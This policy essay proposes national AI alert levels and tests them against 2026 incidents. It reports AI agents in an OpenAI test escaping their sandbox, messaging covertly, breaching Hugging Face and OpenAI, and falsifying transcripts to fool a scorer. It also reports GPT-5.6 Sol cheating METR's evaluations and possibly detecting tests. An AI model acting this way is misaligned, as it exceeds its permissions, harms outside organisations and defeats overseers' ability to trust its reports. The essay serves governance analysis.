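Under Kelly's plan, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), federal agencies would set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards required at each. The work would fall to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months, with a plan to implement them.

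Kelly took the idea from two older systems. The Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories, largely by how much radioactive material they hold and how far the harm from a release could reach. Biosafety levels, which run from 1 to 4, set the precautions laboratories must take with microbes. A teaching laboratory that grows harmless bacteria needs little more than clean benches and hand-washing, while scientists who study Ebola work at level 4, in sealed suits or with sealed cabinets. In both systems, a higher grade requires stricter safeguards before anything has gone wrong, and Kelly wants the same for AI.

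Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, much as bank examiners work inside large banks. They would have full access to the models and facilities, and would review safeguards while a model was still being built. This largely answers the objection that developers grade themselves. But Kelly does not specify who would assign each model to a level. If the company chose the level and the examiners checked only the safeguards for that level, the company could still save money by choosing a lower one.

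The plan is vaguer about what happens to a company that falls short. Its detailed penalties appear in a part about military and intelligence systems, where a contractor that knowingly hid a serious risk could face civil liability. Kelly describes no power to delay or withdraw a commercial model with inadequate safeguards.

### A hazard level for one model and an alert level for a country

Scientists can study Ebola for years in a level 4 laboratory in the middle of a city without any health alert. If the virus escaped, the city would have an emergency, but Ebola would still be a level 4 agent. Laboratory staff use the biosafety level to decide how to contain the virus, while officials issue an alert to warn everyone else that they may be in danger.

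An AI model's hazard level would be equally insensitive to much of what matters outside the company. The table gives some invented examples.

| Event | Hazard level of the model | Alert level for the country |
|---|---|---|
| Testers find that the model can break into well-defended networks | Rises | Probably rises |
| Thieves copy the model's weights | Unchanged | Rises |
| Hospitals fix the weaknesses that the model can exploit | Unchanged | Falls |
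| A foreign developer releases an equally capable model to anyone who wants it | Unchanged | Rises |

The two kinds of level also have different audiences. A developer that learned its model was at level 3 would know which safeguards to install, but a hospital manager who read the same news would not know whether to call in extra staff that night.

Hazard levels could still trigger a national alert. For example, the government might adopt a rule that it issues its lowest alert, with advice for hospitals, the first time any model reaches the third cyber level. Kelly's examiners would be well placed to start this process, since they would see the evidence before the public could use the model. But someone would have to write that rule and give the examiners a quick way to reach the officials who advise hospitals.

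### Whether six months is enough

The deadline looks optimistic. In June the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that another federal framework relied on measurements that did not exist. There were no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, or even cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capability, and the institute expected developing them to take several years. It was also concerned that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would develop the methods jointly with the companies it was supposed to measure. That center is part of NIST, so Kelly's plan could easily have the same problems.

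The cyber levels are the most realistic part of the timetable. AISI has practice networks of varying difficulty, OpenAI has published definitions, and Trump told American agencies in June to develop their own cyber test. There is no agreed method, but officials could probably turn this work into a usable first version in six months. They could also test it on real incidents, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

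Alert levels for loss of control are harder to set, because a model that behaves well in a test may have recognised that it was being tested. For biological weapons, officials would have test scores and expert opinion, but no series of AI-assisted attacks to check them against. It would be sensible to publish the cyber levels first and mark the others as provisional, because a single deadline for all three might produce levels that looked equally reliable but differed greatly in quality.

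The institute's larger worry was that if Congress displaced state AI laws immediately and left the federal standards for later, there could be a period when neither protected anyone. Kelly does not propose displacing state law, so a missed deadline would do less damage under his plan.

### What a level would measure

Officials would also have to decide what each level means. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss standard risk tiers for advanced AI. They favoured tiers based on numbers, because these show how a dangerous capability relates to the expected harm. They pointed to nuclear safety and aviation, where modelling risk in this way is best practice. Where nobody can produce a credible number, they wanted a systematic qualitative assessment instead.

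One simple way to put a number on a model's hazard is to count only the harm it adds. Let p₀ be the yearly chance of a particular attack without the model, p₁ the chance with it, and L the loss. Then:

Added expected harm = (p₁ − p₀)L

Suppose, hypothetically, that an attack would cause $10 billion in harm and that a new model raises its yearly chance from 1 to 2 per cent. The added expected harm is $100 million a year. If attackers could do the same thing with models they already have, the new model doesn't raise the chance and adds no expected harm. Anthropic made roughly this defence in June, when it argued that weaker models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5.

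If a hazard scale grades each model by the harm it adds, then once one dangerous model is freely available, the next would get a low grade, even though the country is in more danger than it was a year earlier. Such a scale would therefore need a separate measure of total danger alongside it, which is closer to what an alert level is for.

Expected harm can also hide differences that matter to a government. A model that raises the chance of a $500 million attack by 20 percentage points scores $100 million, the same as the model in the example. Hospitals and banks could prepare for this smaller, likelier attack with ordinary security work. The rarer attack might be a catastrophe that no company could survive, and most ministers would want stronger precautions against it. They would need to see the probability and the size of the loss separately, as critics of the colour-coded terrorism alerts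 recommended in 2002.

These calculations all need estimates of p, which nobody can yet check against a record for AI. The Oxford experts concluded that a complete standard would require further work. Seventeen months later, Kelly was still complaining that there was no common measuring stick.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce the risks of powerful technologies, has proposed assigning AI systems to tiers by how many of three broad qualities they are strong in: autonomy, generality and intelligence. This method does not require an estimate of harm.

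| Tier | Strong in | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT0 | None of the three | No requirement | No requirement |
| RT1 | One | No requirement | Safety audits by national authorities, including attacks by testers with and without access to the system's internal workings |
| RT2 | Two | Registration with the national authority | Official approval of the company's assessment that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level |

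The higher tiers begin with artificial general intelligence. The requirements rise gradually and start early, since a developer would have to register an RT2 system before training it. But the qualities used to set the tiers are a loose guide to danger. A specialised program that was very good at breaking into hospital networks, and did nothing else without instructions, might count as strong only in intelligence. That would place it at RT1, below a versatile and fairly independent office assistant. Officials would also have to agree on what "strong" means, so the problem of measurement would remain.

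European practice leaves more of the work to developers. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, draws mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. METR wrote it from the point of view of an imaginary developer and left sections blank for a company to complete. A shared template makes companies' promises easier to compare, but it doesn't put them on a common scale, because two developers can fill in the same blank differently.

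Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published another framework in October. It would have NIST write risk-based standards for systems that could cause a catastrophe, and have developers report incidents such as the failure of a critical safeguard. There are no alert levels in MeriTalk's account of the framework. The framework includes a secure line to China for serious AI incidents, modelled on the Cold War hotline. A government could use such a line to warn China before raising an alert.

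### Powers without levels

The strongest proposals of the autumn are about what a government may forbid. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious bills on advanced AI in early December: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act from three members of the House. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to have models evaluated, and the government could block dangerous ones. Schiff's bill goes furthest, because developers would need approval before releasing any advanced model.

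An approval scheme acts on capability evidence before anyone is hurt, which is much better than waiting for an incident. It can still end in a yes-or-no decision about one model. A regulator with doubts would want to approve a release to a few hundred defenders first, as OpenAI did with Astra's cyber abilities, and could use a scale to decide when that was appropriate. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal published on 4 December, would likewise require independent testing before companies use or deploy certain systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones.

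The AI Kill Switch Act would create a graduated response to a narrow set of incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that companies would have 15 days to tell the Department of Homeland Security about a covered incident. The department could then order a slowdown or a shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents that happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing".

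These exclusions are reasonable because they keep companies from being punished for looking for problems. But they also rule out test results such as Zero Energy, which are the evidence a graduated alert is supposed to use. Even the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu introduced the bill, might not be covered, because the agents were in an internal evaluation and ran on an unreleased OpenAI model. Kelly's plan would complement Lieu's bill quite well, since it provides for the use of test results and the bill has fines and the orders that the plan lacks.

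The British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed gaps in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. The first was that harms and acceptable risks are undefined, and the second was the lack of legal powers to get access to models. AISI produces some of the best capability evidence in the world, but it tests models only when developers cooperate. The committee had also heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

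The committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could demand independent checks of a company's safety claims, pause risky training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service. Those powers differ enough in severity to be assigned to several levels of a scale. The committee also wants companies to report near misses, which would give officials evidence from events as well as from tests.

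Under this plan AISI would provide the technical evidence, ministers would decide which risks the country should accept, and the regulator would enforce the limits. The division is sound as long as ministers choose the limits in advance. How much risk to tolerate is a political choice, and voters can remove a minister who makes it badly. If ministers also decided case by case whether a model had exceeded the limits, which is a technical question, they would face the suspicion of political motives that damaged the American colour code. Britain's terrorism analysts already make the equivalent judgement without ministers.

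### Is a scale without legal powers only an announcement?

For the most part, the upper levels of a scale depend on the government having the power to restrict a model. Without that power, it can do little at the top level except ask the developer to act. The colour-coded terrorism alerts had a similar weakness, since states and cities could ignore an orange alert and increasingly did.

The lower levels depend much less on compulsion. A government can use existing powers to tell its own hospitals to patch their systems, put its cyber staff on longer shifts and warn private companies. It can also use contracts. Kelly notes that the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 on bringing commercial AI into military and intelligence work. The Pentagon could refuse to buy a model whose safeguards did not match its hazard level. Its influence on the largest developers would be limited, because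 $200 million is a modest sum for them, but it could probably set this condition without waiting for a new regulator.

A published level can also carry weight in court. Kelly argues that without standards, judges are unsure how to decide who is liable for harm. With a scale, a victim's lawyer could ask why a company had applied level 2 safeguards to a level 3 model. The Whakaari case suggests this effect may be limited, because the High Court cleared the island's leaseholder. A scale would have to name who must act at each level before a court could hold anyone to it.

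The June suspension of Anthropic's models was the opposite failure, in which a legal power was used without a scale of alert levels. If new powers also lack levels, the same failure might happen again with a firmer legal basis.

If a government could gain only one new power at first, access to models before release would be a better choice than the power to ban them. A developer that expects a bad grade has a strong reason to keep testers out, and without test results officials would have to set the alert level from rumours and press releases. They could hardly use a ban fairly without the same evidence.

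## A four-level AI alert scale tried on the events of 2026

Early access to models would give officials test results, but they would still have to agree beforehand how to respond to each kind of result. The four-level scale below is invented for illustration and covers only cyberattacks, where the evidence is best.

| Level | Trigger | Issuer | Audience | Action package | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
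| Routine | None | Nobody, because the other levels lapse to this one | Developers and government testers | Normal testing before release | None |
| Watch | A model completes a whole attack on a weakly defended network in a government test; or a developer cannot rule out a more dangerous ability, or finds that its agents have got out of a test environment | Head of the government's testing institute | Developers and, in private, operators of hospitals, power grids and other infrastructure | More tests of the model and its closest rivals; a notice to operators with a short list of fixes | After 90 days |
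| Heightened | A model breaks into hardened systems without human help, or AI agents break into a real organisation on their own | A minister, on the advice of an independent technical panel | The same, plus a summary for the public | Only vetted users get the model's hacking abilities; developers tighten security around it; operators patch in stages and staff their security teams at night | After 30 days |
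| Emergency | AI agents, or attackers using AI, are disrupting essential services or are about to, and the heightened measures cannot stop them | Head of government | Everyone | Emergency powers that the law lists in advance, such as suspending a model or disconnecting a network | After 14 days, unless the legislature votes to extend |

Officials could extend an alert only with current evidence. They would also need a clearer legal power to restrict a developer. The watch level is mild and mostly private so that developers have less reason to keep quiet.

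*After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino's memo to the White House, recommends something similar. American intelligence officials would track signs that AI was approaching a dangerous threshold and tie those signs to responses, such as stronger export controls. A council would call in outside experts once an incident passed a set severity. The memo leaves officials to define the thresholds.

### Mythos Preview in April

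By mid-April AISI had reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The model also succeeded 73 per cent of the time on AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. However, AISI had told the model to attack and had given it access to the network. Nobody was defending that network, and the test did not penalise the model for actions that would normally set off alarms. The model failed to complete a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, which targets industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems.

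This evidence fits the watch level, but the fit is weak support for the scale, because anyone who writes the trigger now already knows the result.

Britain took some of the watch measures without having a scale. On 15 April, in *AI cyber threats*, the ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) asked business leaders to discuss cyber risk at board level, obtain a basic security certificate and sign up for a free service that warns of possible attacks. Six days later, in *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*, Black (2026), writing for the communications regulator Ofcom, told operators of essential services to assess the risk from the new models and take appropriate action.

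Neither letter had an end date, but a watch alert issued on 15 April would have lapsed on 14 July unless AISI had current evidence to extend it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* would have provided some. It reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview solved the 32-step network in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. By then, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also solved the 32-step network.

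Officials described the same April result differently. Kendall and Jarvis called the model "substantially more capable" at cyberattacks than any that AISI had assessed, while Black called it "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities. An official who agreed with Black might have kept the alert level at routine and cited Bruce Schneier, a security expert who, according to The Record, warned that early claims risked overstating the immediate threat. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports another sceptical argument, which is that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and was launched without causing a catastrophe.

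Watch was a reasonable choice because the test had no defenders, so its result could not meet a trigger about hardened systems. The measures at that level were also light enough that Black's reader could have accepted them. A colleague could still reply that a few quiet weeks prove little, and that a second company with the same capability is a reason for more concern. He might have wanted the heightened level, since the ministers' letter put the doubling time for AI capabilities at four months, down from eight.

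### The attack on Hugging Face in July

In July OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, which gives an agent a piece of software and a flaw to exploit. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but they could install software through an internal server. They found flaws in that server that gave them internet access, and they left one another messages in its folder names. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in these messages were among the 198 unsolved ones.

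On 10 July an agent found login credentials exposed on the internet for Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Over the next two days agents used stolen credentials and two previously unknown flaws to run their own code on dozens of the company's servers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and 700 in the attack. It concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The agents believed the scorer would reject a right answer obtained by the wrong method, but OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

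The public knew almost none of this on 16 July, when Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the break-in. The company knew AI agents had carried out the attack from start to finish and had reached some internal data and credentials. It had found no tampering with the models it hosts for the public and had reported the attack to law enforcement. It did not know which model the agents were using.

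AI agents had broken into a real organisation, but no essential service was at risk, so the heightened level fits and the emergency level does not. A minister could have carried out only part of the action package that day, since nobody can restrict access to an unidentified model. Operators could still have staffed their security teams overnight and looked for similar intrusions. Two days earlier, the White House had announced a suitable channel for alerting them, a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle that passes information about threats and fixes to government and private defenders, as S&P Global reported.

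The restriction on access could also have hurt the defenders. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests for containing real attack code. It had to use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. A government that limits hacking abilities to vetted users would therefore need to vet incident responders before an attack.

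On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. It had deactivated the prototype by 28 July. Donald Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, received a briefing and was monitoring the situation, according to a news report on Rep. Ted Lieu's website.

One official could now have argued for lowering the alert back to "watch". The model mainly responsible was out of use, no criminal had directed it, and OpenAI had run the test with reduced safeguards. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT reduced the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

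Another official could have answered that a company had lost control of its agents for days, and that nobody yet knew how far they had got. She would have been right, because OpenAI's full account in August revealed that the agents had gone on to attack OpenAI itself and gained administrator access to one of its research clusters on 19 July. One of the independent investigators wrote in an essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack might be the last major warning shot. That is speculation, but thirty days at the heightened level would have been a modest sacrifice to find out what had happened.

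### Astra in August and September

The July alert would still have been in force on 7 August, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. This announcement alone fits the watch level. Because the country would already have been at the heightened level, the published level would not have changed, and a hospital would have learned nothing new from it.

The July alert would then have been due to lapse on 15 August. Officials might have extended it because of Astra, a different danger from the one that prompted it. The American terrorism bulletins became a standing warning in much the same way. A government could avoid this by giving each danger its own numbered alert and expiry date, so that the Hugging Face alert could end while the Astra alert continued.

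The Critical designation on 1 September fits the heightened level. A minister could have adopted the limits OpenAI had planned for the model's hacking abilities and applied them to any rival model with the same abilities. OpenAI told its users what to expect, but a heightened alert would also have included advice for hospitals and power companies.

Officials could have disagreed about whether to accept OpenAI's word, because the strongest evidence came from the company's own experts and the outside results were mixed. A cautious official might have waited for a government test, which OpenAI had promised to support in August, but waiting would have left operators without advice while the release went ahead. A sensible rule would let a developer's own finding raise the level but require an independent test to lower it.

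### Three scores for one model

All of these decisions assume that testers can measure what a model can do. In June METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark it. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

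Suppose a government set its alert level by time horizon alone, with watch starting at 8 hours, heightened at 40 and emergency at 160. These invented thresholds correspond to about a day, a week and a month of work.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Alert level |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR counts it as failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Watch |
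| METR discards the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Heightened |
| METR counts it as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Emergency |

The same model on the same tasks could therefore put the country at any level above routine. The confidence intervals add to the uncertainty, since even the one from METR's usual method runs from routine to the edge of heightened. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

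METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other test scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the lowest figure is about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

How to count cheating depends on what the alert is for. A company that wants to know whether a model can replace a programmer should count cheating as failure, because the work did not get done. For a cyber alert, a model that finds an unexpected flaw in its test environment has shown part of the skill that worries officials. Testers should neither credit it with 270 hours of ordinary programming nor record only a failure. They could report the cheating separately, and officials could make a serious case of it a trigger for watch.

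Officials would also have to set the scoring rule before they saw the results. Otherwise, a minister could choose the 11.3-hour figure to avoid a higher alert or the 270-hour figure to justify new powers. When the results span several levels, the cost-loss model suggests taking the cheap measures at once and waiting for better evidence before taking the expensive ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June, that would have meant a watch alert and more tests.

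### When the capability arrives before the meeting

If a capability doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) over t months. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it would grow by about 9 per cent in the two weeks a panel took to meet, and by about 70 per cent during a 90-day watch. A two-week delay would not matter much if progress were that smooth.

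Progress is often uneven, however. The newer version of Mythos Preview solved a network that had defeated the earlier one, although Anthropic had not announced a new model. An alert system that tests models only at release would miss this kind of jump. AISI's older tests were also becoming too easy. Only six of its tasks took a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. A trigger based on those tasks could not have distinguished Mythos Preview from a much more capable successor.

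Attacks move even faster. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports an anonymous claim that the models took hours to carry out an attack that would have taken a human weeks. According to OpenAI's timeline, the models had their first code on a Hugging Face server on Saturday and credentials from four regions by Sunday. A panel that met on Monday would have been too late. A duty officer could be allowed to issue a heightened alert for 72 hours, which would give the panel and minister time to confirm or cancel it.

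A duty officer can act on a warning sign only if someone reports it to her. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, an OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet, which would have met the trigger for watch. But the leaders who dealt with an outage of the same server in early July did not know about the board or did not grasp its importance. They had the server rebuilt and restarted the tests. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made that estimate after improving the monitors with hindsight.

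### Hidden evidence

GPT-5.6 Sol may have detected when it was being tested, since METR saw it reason substantially about its test environment. METR took some comfort from the model's open misbehaviour, because OpenAI had caught that misbehaviour by extensively monitoring its own internal use of the model. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. Less than two weeks after METR's report, OpenAI started the ExploitGym runs without that monitoring.

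The agents in July also worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained small falsifications of this kind. An official using a model's log to decide whether it had cheated would also need an independent record of what the computers had done.

A model that breaks into a hardened network has shown that it can, whether or not it knew it was being tested. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because the model may have behaved well only because it recognised the test. In September OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had gone after forbidden targets in 56 per cent of trials designed to tempt it, and that Astra had done so in none. The improvement may well be real, but an official should want to know whether Astra had recognised the trap before lowering an alert level because of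 this result.

Secrecy also limits the evidence. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on private information. METR did not change its conclusions, but it warned that the public should not treat its evaluation as formal oversight. OpenAI also chose the dates that Wijk and colleagues could investigate, and those dates excluded the later attack on OpenAI's own network.

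Hugging Face disclosed the July attack because it was the victim. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, cites Greenblatt's warning that incidents inside a company's own systems can stay hidden, so the public may see only "the tip of the iceberg". IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* suggests that Congress ask whether OpenAI had rules on when to tell the government, and whether it followed them. An alert scale would need a reporting rule with a deadline. The government could keep reports private at the watch level, which would protect details of unfixed flaws and make companies less reluctant to report.

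### Coming down from a heightened alert

OpenAI could switch off its prototype, but it expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. Rosen and Covino estimate that China's developers are seven to eight months behind the American frontier, which would give them models as capable as those in the July attack by about March 2027. Restricting access to a model therefore only delays the threat, and operators might waste that time if officials lowered the alert as soon as the restriction was in place.

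An expiry rule that demands new evidence for each extension suits terrorist plots better than AI capabilities. A lack of new evidence suggests that a plot has gone away, but an AI capability can remain just as dangerous when testers have nothing to add. The alert would then lapse while the hospitals were still exposed. Allowing officials to extend it by citing the same test would be no better, since they could do that forever.

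A decision to extend an alert should therefore rest on evidence about the defences. Suppose a scan in July finds 400 of a country's 1,000 hospitals vulnerable to a known kind of attack, and another in October finds 30. Officials then have a good reason to end the alert, even though the model is as capable as before. If the October scan still finds 350, they have a good reason to extend the alert and to ask why it has achieved so little.

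Scans for known flaws are not enough, because the agents entered Hugging Face through flaws that nobody knew about. A fully patched hospital could be breached the same way. Hugging Face responded partly by making sure a serious warning reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week. Hospitals could likewise rehearse an intrusion, and officials could lower the alert once most hospitals can detect and contain one quickly enough to keep treating patients.

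Some hospitals will never reach that standard without more money, and attackers' models will keep improving. After two or three extensions, officials should have to send the heightened measures to the legislature as permanent rules with a budget. Night staff and limits on access would then continue under normal law, and the alert could return to routine. Relabelling the level without passing the rules would repeat the plan to rename yellow as "guarded". If the legislature refused to fund the measures, the alert would end anyway, but voters would at least know that the legislature had chosen to accept the risk.
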